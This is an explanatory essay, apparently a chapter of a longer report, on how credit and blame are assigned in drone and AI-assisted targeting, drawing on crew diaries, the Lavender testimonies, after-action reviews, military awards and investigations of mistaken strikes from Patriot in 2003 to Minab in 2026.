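Rauch and Ansari studied the private diaries of 43 current and former members of the American drone programme, including technicians and support staff, and then interviewed each of them. The diarists had written for their own reasons over periods of six months to 12 years. Because they wrote most entries with no researcher in mind, they had less reason to give the answers an interviewer might want. But the participants came through personal referrals, people who keep diaries may brood more than most, and outsiders cannot check anonymous accounts of secret missions.

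Rauch and Ansari conclude that their participants saw themselves as morally culpable and did not blame the technology. They also report seeing no denials of responsibility meant to ease bad feelings. Some of the statements they quote are hard to reconcile with this. A pilot said in his interview that it was "the responsibility of others" to decide whom to target and that he only carried out their decision. A drone operator wrote in her diary, after months of struggling with herself, that it was not her job to question authority, because those who gave the orders had more information.

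These people put the responsibility on their superiors, so the researchers' narrower claim, that nobody blamed the drone, can still be true. That claim is also less surprising than it sounds, because the crew had no machine judgment to blame. A Reaper flew where its pilot sent it and did not recommend whom to kill.

The researchers sorted the participants by how they first coped with mixed feelings about the work, and then recorded who later left.

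| First way of coping | People | Later left |
|---|---|---|
| Held on to military values and the chain of command | 21 | 4 |
| Found a new moral purpose in the work | 15 | 4 |
| Treated it as a job and avoided the moral questions | 7 | 6 |

Avoiding the moral questions seems to have worked badly for the last group, since the only member who stayed was a technician with no part in flying or surveillance. But everyone in that group was also new to the military and had fewer ties to keep them there. Trust in the chain of command may have protected the first group, or people with long careers may have found it harder to leave.

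Diarists who left often said they had lost trust. One could not accept that the authorities paid a bereaved family as much for a dead relative as for a destroyed car. Others objected that they never learned how a person had ended up on their target list.

No one told Lee that they regretted a particular strike or would take it back, which he thinks may be because crews can refuse a shot. According to Brookman-Byrne, they can even abort a strike while the weapon is in the air, such as when a civilian wanders into the blast zone. Having had a real chance to refuse may help people stand by what they did, and it should also make it harder for them to say that someone else decided. But Lee reports only that nobody volunteered such a regret, and people who have killed have strong reasons to believe they were right.

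### Does distance make killing easy?

Critics of drones long argued that crews who kill from another continent see only "blips on a screen" and treat war like a video game. The argument has historical support, because weapons that kill from further away have usually shown the killer less of the victim. Cummings's concept of a moral buffer also includes physical distance.

Lee argues that with drones, being farther from a target no longer means seeing less of what a strike does. He notes that a Reaper crew see more of what follows than a First World War fighter pilot did when firing from about 100 yards. One drone pilot described watching a man for weeks as he ate, drove to the mosque and played with his children, and then seeing the family's grief when others brought them his body. Lee quotes Blair, a Predator pilot, and House, a counsellor to drone crews, who hold that what matters is cognitive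 distance, which depends on how clearly and for how long the crew see a person. The political scientist Terilyn Johnston Huntington argues that prolonged watching offsets the dehumanising effect of distance.

That explanation is plausible, and the crews' stories support it, but researchers who compared strikes found no evidence for it. Campo found no appreciable difference in reactions between people who had tracked a target for a long time and those who had not. High-definition video made no difference either. In the separate interviews with 74 crew members, neither familiarity with the target nor video quality was linked to a higher risk of a negative reaction.

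Watching a target for a long time may have two effects that cancel out. The crew comes to know him as a father and husband, but also has more time to become sure he is the right man than a crew that attacks after a few minutes. None of the studies separated these effects, and they had so few participants that they could have missed a moderate difference.

The evidence against the video-game comparison is stronger. None of Campo's participants thought that flying a drone was like playing a game. An operator quoted by Lee, who had killed from both conventional aircraft and the Reaper, was surprised that the Reaper gave him the same dry mouth and sick feeling in the stomach. However, these reactions do not prove that someone feels the moral weight of a killing. Lee's interviewees knew that many people were watching the live video and that the squadron might show it at the next morning's briefing.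 Some of their tension was probably fear of missing or killing the wrong person in front of others.

Killing became easier for some. About a quarter of Campo's participants reported no significant emotional response to their first kill. One very experienced member of the RAF force told Lee that he was "absolutely cold" when he struck a person, and another missed the thrill of planning an attack. A third, Nige, said the work had come to seem "very, very normal", which troubled him when he looked back. People may also misjudge how much they have changed. Brookman-Byrne reports that only a handful claimed to be unaffected, and that the spouses of two of them laughed at the claim.

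Some crews tried to create emotional distance with words. Michael Haas, a former American airman, recalled in *The War You Never Leave* (2025) that his colleagues made up colourful names for their targets and later struggled with numbness and guilt. Lee found less of this language in the RAF, where crews usually called whatever the enemy did "badness".

The military could also create that distance deliberately. Wayne Phelps, a military insider who wrote a book on drone crews, wants to make remote killing psychologically easier for them. According to The Intercept (2021), he suggests that the person who watches a target's daily life should not be the one who fires or sees the family grieve. His proposal assumes that crews are troubled by what they see, even from far away. Under it, the person who fires would also know less about the target and so be less able to notice a mistake.

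### Why these accounts cannot settle the AI question

Targeting software can divide the work much as Phelps proposes. In the imagined strike on the tanker, the targeting officer orders the attack and watches the explosion, but she has not followed the driver for weeks or kept a laser on his truck.

The drone crews' feelings of responsibility came from doing the work themselves. Tom had held the laser on the farmhouse, and Johnny had searched the road for threats. After a mistake, a crew could ask what they had missed on the screen. The targeting officer can ask that too, but she can also ask why the software labelled a tanker as a missile launcher. The drone crews had no such software that they could partly blame. We therefore can't infer from their guilt that she will feel guilty, or from their loyalty to the chain of command that she will blame her superiors.

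Drone crews were proudest when they protected troops whose danger they could see. It is hard to predict how much pride an officer will feel when she approves 50 targets in a shift. She may never learn whom any of the strikes saved, and if software found all 50 targets, she may think that it did the part that took skill.

One complaint from the diaries does apply to AI-guided targeting. A participant in Rauch and Ansari's study asked how he could know that a man was an insurgent and that the load under a sheet in the man's truck was not part of a harvest. He objected to being given a target without being able to examine why it was chosen. Software can put an officer in the same position, or perhaps a worse one if nobody else in the building can explain the choice.

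### The Lavender testimonies

The best-known accounts by people who used AI to select human targets come from six Israeli intelligence officers. They spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham, who shared their testimony with *The Guardian* before publishing it in April 2024 in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call*. The officers described a system called Lavender, which rated how likely each person in Gaza was to be a militant and produced the list of 37,000 people already mentioned.

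According to the officers, the army checked a sample of the results early in the war, found them about 90 per cent accurate, and then let staff adopt the system's list without examining the reasons for each name. One officer said that he used his 20 seconds per target mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that he added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. Another said that he trusted the statistics more than he trusted soldiers who had just lost friends, and that it was easier because the machine had worked coldly.

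The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal conditions. Outsiders have been unable to inspect the software or the record of approvals, so the public has six accounts that broadly agree and an official denial. Kahn and colleagues doubt these accounts of approval within seconds.

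If the software was only a database and analysts checked every name, the analysts and their commanders are responsible for each choice. If officers only approved the software's choices, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever decided that 90 per cent accuracy and 20 seconds per check were enough. Both sides therefore had something to gain from their version. The officers took a risk in speaking and criticised a policy they had helped to carry out, but their accounts also make their own part look small.

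The six people interviewed resemble the drone crews who said that others had decided. The officer who found killing easier because the machine was cold also described something very close to a moral buffer, though his relief came from the machine's judgment rather than from distance. His account suggests that the effect can occur in a real war, but it does not show how many of his colleagues felt it. The six chose to talk to a critical journalist, so they are unlikely to be typical.

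### Drones that steer themselves at the end

Ukrainian crews use AI for a different job, steering some of their small attack drones over the last stretch to the target. The operator looks for a target through the drone's camera and chooses it, much as a Reaper crew would, then locks onto it. From there, software flies the drone instead of the operator, even if jamming cuts the radio link.

Like a rifle sight that tracks a chosen target, this help may not reduce the operator's sense of agency much. Researchers have not yet questioned these operators about responsibility on a scale close to that of Campo's interviews, so it is not known whether they take full credit for a hit or blame the software for a wrong one. Many of them have also flown drones by hand all the way to the target, so researchers could usefully ask them to compare the two.

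## What do after-action reviews and awards do with credit and blame?

Operators rarely judge their part in a strike by themselves. Their unit usually discusses the mission afterwards, and superiors may recommend someone for a medal. In an after-action review, people are supposed to discuss mistakes without assigning blame, whereas an award singles someone out for praise. Armed forces developed both practices when people did nearly all the work of finding targets, choosing among them and aiming weapons.

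### How a review works

*FM 7-0, Training* (2021) sets out the U.S. Army's basic rules for after-action reviews. A newer circular expands on them and covers quick reviews in combat, according to the Army's summary, *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025).

In a squad or platoon, everyone attends. At company level and above, it may be only the commanders, unit leaders and other key people, because the rest have to carry on with their work. After a training exercise, the leader of the force that played the enemy comes too and explains what it was trying to do. A facilitator, who may belong to the unit or come from outside, leads the group through four questions:

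1. What was supposed to happen? The group goes back to the commander's guidance and the tasks it had to perform.
2. What did happen? People of different ranks describe what they saw, often in time order.
3. What was right or wrong with it? They compare their performance with the Army's standard for the task, and consider whether their decisions were ethical, effective and efficient.
4. How should the unit do it next time? They agree on changes and on who has to make them.

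According to the U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013), reviews have the same four parts in training and in operations. The guide allows 30 to 45 minutes for a platoon and about two hours for a battalion, but a review can be much simpler. In one example, a squad has just destroyed an enemy observation post in an exercise, and the leader goes over the fight using pine cones to represent the soldiers.

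The field manual tells participants to concentrate on what went wrong, not on the person responsible. If they must point to someone, they should say "the platoon leader" instead of the lieutenant's name. This can make criticism less personal but not anonymous, because a platoon has only one leader.

Reviews do assign role-based responsibility for the future. When the unit decides who must make each change, that person acquires a duty, whether or not they caused the problem. Even a training officer who was not working during the strike can be given this responsibility.

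### Why candour depends on keeping discipline out

The 2013 guide warns against turning the review into a critique, because people stop speaking openly when a discussion dwells only on faults. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) explains this more fully, using research on performance appraisals. People who think an assessment could lead to punishment are more defensive and less willing to share information. Assessors also become less accurate when they know that administrative decisions depend on their ratings.

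Firefighters seem to value the same protection. *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations*, a review of safety methods that hospitals might borrow, quotes a firefighter who liked after-action reviews because they allowed people "to say something without retribution". *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* cites a survey of 67 fire crews in which crews that held reviews more often tended to have a stronger sense that their crew took safety seriously. The reviews may have created that sense, or crews that already cared about safety may have held more reviews.

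Suppose the analyst in the tanker strike admits that she accepted the label without looking at the truck. That may be the most useful thing anyone says in the review. If she is disciplined for it, the next analyst will probably say that she looked, even if she didn't. But the driver's family may feel that nobody has answered for his death if nothing happens to her. Armed forces try to avoid this dilemma by leaving misconduct to a separate formal inquiry.

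In practice the two are hard to keep apart. Units must record the lessons of a review, and their written report goes to the next higher commander, who may pass it on. Commanders also use the results to assess the unit's performance, and the facilitator may be one of its own leaders. The manual has the facilitator leave at the end so the unit can talk in private, but its rules only set the tone of the conversation and don't guarantee protection from prosecution. Speaking up after an exercise risks embarrassment, but an officer who speaks up after a mistaken strike may risk her career. Candour in training is therefore weak evidence that people will be equally candid after killing the wrong person.

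### Do reviews improve performance?

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 people or teams. They measured the benefit of debriefing with *d*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. The average *d* was 0.67, or 0.54 without three studies with unusually large effects.

They describe 0.67 as an improvement of about 25 per cent. Their percentages match a rise from the 50th percentile to about the 75th. On that reading, the average person who had a debrief would do better than roughly three-quarters of those who had none. The 25 per cent doesn't mean that an analyst would label 25 per cent more trucks correctly.

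A larger analysis by Keiser and Arthur (2021), *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, found an average effect of 0.79 across 61 studies, with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted only performance, while Keiser and Arthur included several kinds of training outcome. According to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a plain-language summary for child welfare agencies, these included attitudes such as satisfaction and confidence. The higher figure therefore doesn't prove that reviews improve performance more than the earlier analysis suggested.

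The analyses disagree about whether recordings make reviews more effective. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found almost the same benefit with video or other electronic aids (0.66) as without them (0.62), and when they removed the three outlying studies, the benefit was slightly lower with aids (0.53) than without (0.62). However, only six samples had definitely not used such aids. Keiser and Arthur, who had more studies, concluded that objective records consistently made reviews more effective, especially when the participants led the review. QIC-WD adds that records matter less when an expert reviews one person's performance with that person.

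A likely reason is that the expert already knows what a recording would show. If so, records should be particularly useful after an AI-assisted strike, because a facilitator who watched the analyst throughout would still not know what the software had displayed at each moment. Many reviews make little use of technology, however. In *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)*, Keiser examined 113 reviews in 91 studies and found that only 52 per cent used technology to give people feedback on the task.

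This evidence supports holding reviews, but it comes mostly from training. Only six of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's samples involved real work rather than simulation, and 28 of the 46 were medical. Trainees also usually find out how an exercise ended, whereas a targeting cell may never learn who was in a truck it targeted. Nor does a better score after a review show that people judge their own share of the credit or blame correctly, since a team could improve while its members still gave the software too much or too little credit.

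### Reviewing the machine

The Army's four questions work well for people because people can answer them, but software can't explain in the review why it drew a box around a tanker.

Jonathan Dodge and colleagues adapted the after-action review to deal with this problem. In their After-Action Review for AI, a person judges an AI agent by going through a series of its decisions. The reviewer first learns the rules and what the agent is meant to achieve. For each stretch of play, the reviewer says what should happen next, watches what the agent does, and tries to explain why, using whatever explanation the system provides. At the end, the reviewer considers whether to let the agent make such decisions for them, and what would have to change.

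Committing to an expectation beforehand makes it harder to claim afterwards that the agent's choice was obvious. Participants in the group's early studies reported that the method helped them organise their thoughts. In a later experiment, people who used it found more of an agent's faults than people who did not. But the agents were playing a strategy game built on StarCraft II, and the reviewers had not helped them kill anyone. An officer who relied on the software has her own conduct to defend, so she may be too quick to find fault with the software.

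### Asking operators where they felt responsible

Dodge's method can reveal when a machine is unreliable, but it doesn't cover what the operator could have done about it. Kate Devitt, a researcher at the University of Queensland, has proposed questions to assess this. She holds that moral responsibility requires knowledge of the situation, freedom to decide, and the ability to act as one intends. Researchers already have tests of how well people understand a situation, so her questions, which she calls responsibility probes, focus on the other two conditions.

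Devitt adds the probes to the critical decision method, an established interview technique in which a person goes back over a decision. They come under three headings:

- Agency: where the operator felt free to apply his or her own considerations, and where that freedom ended.
- Capability: where the operator felt that he or she had the skill, knowledge and ability to decide.
- Responsibility: where the operator felt responsible, where he or she did not, and how he or she worked out which person or system was responsible.

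Under each heading, the interviewer also asks which features of the process affected how responsible the operator felt. These answers are more informative than a single responsibility rating for the whole mission, because an operator who rates herself five out of seven may have felt fully responsible when choosing the aircraft and not at all when accepting the label. If many operators stop feeling responsible at the same screen, its designers know which screen to examine.

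Devitt treats moral disengagement, in which people feel too little responsibility, and moral injury, in which they feel more than their role warrants, as opposite faults. She suspects that operators feel less responsible when they defer to automation and more responsible when they distrust it, but says this needs more research. The probes are a proposal, and it remains to be seen whether people answer them accurately.

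### Reviewing the strike on the tanker

This example is invented. The unit planned for analysts to look for a second sign, such as launch rails, before accepting any "missile launcher" label. At 14:02:10 the label appeared on a truck that was carrying water, and the analyst accepted it six seconds later. Nobody had looked for a second sign when the targeting officer ordered the attack at 14:02:50.

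A review that used only the Army's questions might stop there and send the analyst for retraining. The facilitator instead asks both women Devitt's questions about their own decision.

| | Analyst, accepting the label | Officer, ordering the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Free to reject the label, but 40 more were waiting | Free to refuse the strike |
| Capability | Could see the footage, but had never learned what the model mistakes for a launcher | Knew what launchers look like, but could see only the label |
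| Felt responsibility | Low, because she expected the officer to check | High, because she gave the order |

Together, the women's answers show that the analyst was relying on the officer to check, while the officer assumed the analyst already had. Neither could have seen this fault alone. The officer also feels more responsible, although only the analyst had footage to check.

The group then tests the model, using Dodge's idea of predicting before looking. The participants take 20 stored clips of water tankers and guess that the model will call two of them launchers. The model mislabels seven, six of them filmed from directly overhead. The participants decide they would trust its labels for trucks seen from the side, but not from above. They ask the software manager to add a warning to overhead views and the operations officer to put the footage on the targeting officer's screen.

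If the truck had been a launcher, the analyst would still have spent six seconds on it and the officer would still have seen no footage. The unit would have needed the same changes, but it might never have looked for them after a successful strike. Some evidence suggests that it would have missed a chance to improve. Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi reported in 2005 that Israeli soldiers on a navigation course improved more when they reviewed both their successes and their failures than when they reviewed only their failures.

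When such questions are asked after a death, people who know that the driver died may remember doubts they didn't have at the time, or forget doubts they did have. Devitt recommends using these methods before a system goes into service, and in a simulation the interviewer could ask the questions before revealing what was in the truck. Operators may also incriminate themselves. "I didn't feel able to judge it, but I accepted it" tells a designer something they need to know, but a prosecutor could use it against the operator. The questions require people to talk about their own conduct, which the Army's rule against naming culprits was meant to avoid, so the answers probably need stronger protection than an ordinary review offers.

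People may also learn to give the answers they think reviewers want. *Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* describes Major Plato, a simulation run by a language model in which officer cadets at Hungary's Ludovika University of Public Service face ethical dilemmas. Cadets often noticed what the system appeared to reward and quickly adopted stock terms, such as "proportionality", that didn't fit the situation well. The debriefing exposed their weak reasoning. The article recommends that instructors assess cadets' reasons rather than whether their choices match the AI's. These are classroom observations without a comparison group, but an officer who says she "exercised appropriate judgment" should likewise be asked what she looked at.

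### A medal for fighting from far away

After-action reviews mostly credit the unit, by listing what it did that is worth repeating, while medals credit individuals. In 2013 the United States had difficulty agreeing on what someone working through a screen must do to earn a medal.

That February, the defence secretary, Leon Panetta, announced a Distinguished Warfare Medal for people such as drone crews and cyber operators, who could have an extraordinary effect on a battle from far away. It was to rank above the Bronze Star, which some soldiers receive for heroism in combat, and the Purple Heart, which goes to the wounded. Veterans' groups and members of Congress objected to the ranking. Panetta's successor, Chuck Hagel, cancelled the medal in April, before anyone had received it, and asked instead for a small device to attach to existing medals.

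The Pentagon introduced the R device, a letter R for "remote" worn on a medal, in 2016. It marks an award for hands-on use of a weapon system, or other warfighting activity, that had a direct and immediate effect on an operation. A separate V still stands for valour. Someone with an R can therefore receive credit for what their work achieved without the award implying that it was dangerous.

Both the medal and the device recognize operators for their effect on the fighting. The 2013 dispute was over whether an effect achieved without risk to the operator deserved such a high rank. Hardly anyone needed to ask whether the effect was the operator's own, because drone crews did the flying and aiming themselves.

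With AI assistance, that can no longer be taken for granted, and the criteria for the R device don't specify how much of the work must be the recipient's. A sensor operator who guides a missile by hand plainly qualifies. A targeting officer who approves the top item on a list does almost nothing by hand, but her click may have a larger effect on the battle. If "other warfighting activity" covers her, AI assistance would not reduce her award, and might make it easier to earn by letting her approve more strikes.

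*Assessing Algorithmic Influence* points out that a person may be honoured for a good decision that the machine actually made. This is the reverse of the moral crumple zone, since the nearest human absorbs praise instead of blame. Onlookers may give the machine some of the credit, as they did in the driving experiment by Longin and colleagues, but an awards board can give credit only to a person or to nobody.

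A board that wanted to reward judgment would look for occasions when the officer added something, such as by catching a false label. These are hard to find, because a strike she rightly refused has no obvious "direct and immediate effect" to mention in a citation. Software could make this imbalance worse. One risk Devitt lists of using AI tools outside their purpose is that tools for measuring human performance could be used unfairly to recommend promotions, postings and medals. Such a tool would rate the analyst's six seconds highly if it measured speed.

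### Points for hits on video

Ukraine rewards results much more directly. Under a scheme that began in 2024, drone units submit video of their strikes and receive points for hits that officials confirm. They can spend the points on drones and other equipment in Brave1, a government-backed online market.

The scheme assigns points to each kind of target. In 2025, destroying a tank earned 40 points and damaging one earned 20. Killing a soldier earned 6 points, later raised to 12. Capturing a soldier with the help of a drone earned more than killing one, so a points scheme can reward at least some forms of restraint.

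The points system rewards hits that a stranger can see on film, and it credits the unit. The number of points does not depend on the crew's danger, their skill, their reasons for choosing the target or how the drone was steered. A tank earns the same points whether a pilot flew the drone all the way into it or locked on and let software finish the job, and the video may look much the same in either case. AI assistance is therefore rewarded indirectly, since a unit that hits more targets with its help earns more points and can buy more drones.

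The points system makes sense as a way to supply an army, because equipment goes to the crews who use it well. It is much less useful as a record of who deserves credit, because a pilot can't tell from the total how many hits were due to his own flying, and a unit whose software improves will look more skilful even if its people have not changed. The system also resembles the "maximize profit" setting in the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, since the state specifies what it wants more of and leaves the crew to decide how to get it, although those experiments studied cheating and destroying an enemy tank is not cheating.

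Checking the video guards against invented hits but is less certain to catch a wrong target. If Ukraine's officials had to assess the strike on the water tanker from the overhead footage that misled the model, they might also mistake the burning tanker for a launcher and pay the unit for destroying one.

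## Whom do strike investigations blame?

After a strike kills the wrong people, a commander may order a formal investigation as well as a review. The investigator may have to decide, for each person involved, whether a careful person would have made the same mistake, which nobody has to decide in a review. That decision can end a career or lead to a trial.

### From inquiry to penalty

In the US Army, strike investigations usually follow Army Regulation 15-6. A commander appoints an officer, normally senior to anyone whose conduct is in question, to gather records and sworn statements. The officer decides which facts the evidence shows are more likely true than not, then recommends what action to take. The commander can accept, change or reject the findings and recommendations, and often belongs to the same chain of command as the people who carried out the strike.

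Witnesses have more to lose in a strike investigation than in a review. If investigators suspect a service member of an offence, military law requires them to warn that person of the right to stay silent. The analyst in the tanker strike could then refuse to explain why she accepted the label after six seconds. Partly for this reason, American forces run separate safety investigations, in which they can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to discipline them.

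The penalty depends on the degree of fault. If the analyst made every check her job required and the truck looked like a launcher, she made a reasonable mistake, which is no offence. If she skipped a check a careful analyst would have made, she was negligent, and that can be enough for the military offence of dereliction of duty. If she knew the truck might well be civilian and accepted the label anyway, she was reckless. International lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for the war crime of attacking civilians.

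Negligence usually leads to an administrative penalty, such as a letter of reprimand, which requires no trial but can stop an officer's promotion. A commander can also impose minor punishments directly or send the case towards a court-martial, where the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and judges them on the information reasonably available at the time. Lawyers call the second principle the Rendulic rule, after a German general whom an American tribunal at Nuremberg cleared in 1948 of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. The judges thought he might have been wrong that the destruction was necessary, but held that the situation as it appeared to him justified his decision.

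### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire by itself. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary traces this error partly to classification rules that covered missiles worldwide instead of the ones Iraq was likely to fire. The Tornado gave no identification signal, probably because its equipment had failed. The crew had little outside information because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They had about a minute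 to decide, and thought they were defending themselves. Their training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise a false alarm.

In the second case, the system misidentified White's aircraft as a ballistic missile. *Army of None* (2018), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, reports that an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers without realising that the system was in automatic mode and would then fire. If that account is right, the officer meant only to prepare the launchers, and the system determined when they fired.

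The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust it. The board recommended giving operators more control. Patriot had been built for heavy missile attacks, but in this war it faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If it mistook one flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would report about ten false missiles, more than the nine real ones.

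Both reports attribute the fault mainly to equipment, training and the way the Army used automation. There is no public record of any punishment for either crew. Neither the British summary nor the Board's report was meant to assign individual blame, so the absence of such a record doesn't show that a disciplinary inquiry cleared each operator.

### Uruzgan and Kabul

People, not software, identified the targets in the 2010 Uruzgan and 2021 Kabul strikes. The strikes are still useful comparisons because the people involved were spread over several sites, and a mistaken belief grew stronger as it passed between them. A false label from a computer could spread in the same way.

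On 21 February 2010, a Predator drone crew in Nevada followed three vehicles for more than three hours near American and Afghan troops in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. Analysts in Florida watched the same video and at one point reported children. The crew doubted the report, and the ground commander heard about adolescents instead. By the time helicopters attacked, the vehicles were about 12 kilometres from the troops and heading away. The attack killed as many as 23 civilians.

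Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated under Regulation 15-6, criticised the Predator crew for "inaccurate and unprofessional reporting". He also faulted command posts for failing to give the ground commander evidence that the vehicles were no threat. Commanders were then slow to report the civilian deaths. General Stanley McChrystal, who led coalition forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, admonished two others and asked the Air Force to investigate the crew, but nobody faced a court-martial.

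The Kabul strike came three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. Expecting another attack, a strike team followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours because it matched their intelligence. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the supposed explosives in his car were probably water containers. A missile from a Reaper drone killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

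Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found no violation of the law of war. He called the strike an honest mistake and blamed errors in carrying it out, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs). He left discipline to the commanders, who recommended none. In December 2021 the Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, described "a breakdown in process" and denied that negligence or poor leadership had caused it.

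### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

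American databases still listed the school site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Bloomberg gives the fullest account of how it became a target, based on conversations with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to the summary in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. By 2017, walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base, and a 2018 image showed a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. An analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

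Officials have given different accounts of who or what was at fault. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who said in March that human analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. By this account, the site was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades, so no AI had to find it. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* likewise cites officials who thought AI was an "unlikely" cause and human error was more probable.

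Later reports put more of the blame on commanders. Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets. By September, officials in the Bloomberg account were also blaming staff at Central Command, which ran the war, for trusting Maven too much. Some users had expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions. O'Connor (2026) lists all three explanations in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*: outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

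Palantir told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault, and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government had primary responsibility for the data. Palantir's denial and the officials' account could both be true, because software can work as designed and still lead people to trust it too much. If staff missed the old data because Maven did not flag it, they made an error of omission.

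After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) describes dozens of changes to Maven, although the system still cannot correct the military's main databases by itself. The changes suggest such checks were feasible, but they do not show that Palantir had a duty to provide them earlier. American courts generally refuse to accept later repairs as proof of negligence, because doing so would discourage people from making them.

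The accounts are less consistent about the warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that the alerts were in the Pentagon's target-development platform. If Maven users saw those alerts, the system did not fail to warn them. The reports may describe different programs or different people. An officer who never saw a warning has a good excuse, while a commander who saw one and went ahead may have been reckless.

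Other decisions came long before the strike. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Torpey, and no such specialist reviewed the site before the missiles were launched. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre also scrapped a records database while developing an AI assistant. An investigator who interviews only the people who handled the target would miss whoever made those cuts.

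A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a first version in April. Cohen's sources said that Central Command then let only a handful of officers see the interviews, although they could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. By early July, Central Command had also not ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay arose because investigators had to examine failures going back years.

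In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor writes that they were still unreleased on 26 November. Everything known about the inquiry therefore comes from officials and other unnamed sources, some of whom may want to deflect blame from their own part of the organisation.

The UN mission used a different standard, lower than the one for a criminal conviction, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Torpey quotes its conclusion that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence" and that the United States acted recklessly. Torpey calls the crime an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes calls it an attack on a civilian object. The mission can't punish anyone, and its finding concerns a state rather than a particular officer.

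### The four cases side by side

| Case | What the machine contributed | What the people knew | Whom or what the inquiry faulted | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Classified two friendly aircraft as missiles | The Tornado gave no identification signal, and the crew had about a minute | Classification rules, equipment, training and too much automation | None on public record |
| Uruzgan, 2010 | Drone video, with no automatic identification | Analysts had reported children, but the ground commander heard a weaker version | Predator crew, command posts and officers who reported late | Four reprimands and two admonishments |
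| Kabul, 2021 | Drone video, with no automatic identification | The car matched the intelligence, but nobody knew who the driver was | Confirmation bias, poor communication and errors in execution | None |
| Minab, 2026 | Recommended the site and, by officials' accounts, did not flag the old data | An analyst had noted changes, and commanders reportedly had warnings | Unpublished; officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on Maven | None announced by late November |

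### How the outcome distorts judgment

Investigators already know how the strike ended, which makes it hard for them to judge what people should have known beforehand. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by having people read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 per cent. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, but knowing it still influenced their answers.

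In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested a question closer to the one an investigator faces. When people judged the risk of flooding in advance, 24 per cent thought a city should pay for a precaution against it. When others learned that a flood had occurred, 57 per cent found the city negligent for not having taken the precaution. Warning people about hindsight made no significant difference, so investigators may find the Rendulic rule hard to apply even when they know it.

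*Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even when the decision-maker had the same information. In a 1988 study by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, students judged decisions such as a doctor's choice to operate on a heart patient. They rated the doctor's thinking as worse if the patient died than if he recovered. Participants who were asked agreed that the outcome should not affect such ratings.

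Said told reporters that a child was visible in the Kabul video two minutes before the launch, but that a viewer would notice only by looking for one. Anyone who watches the video today will look for children because they already know that seven died.

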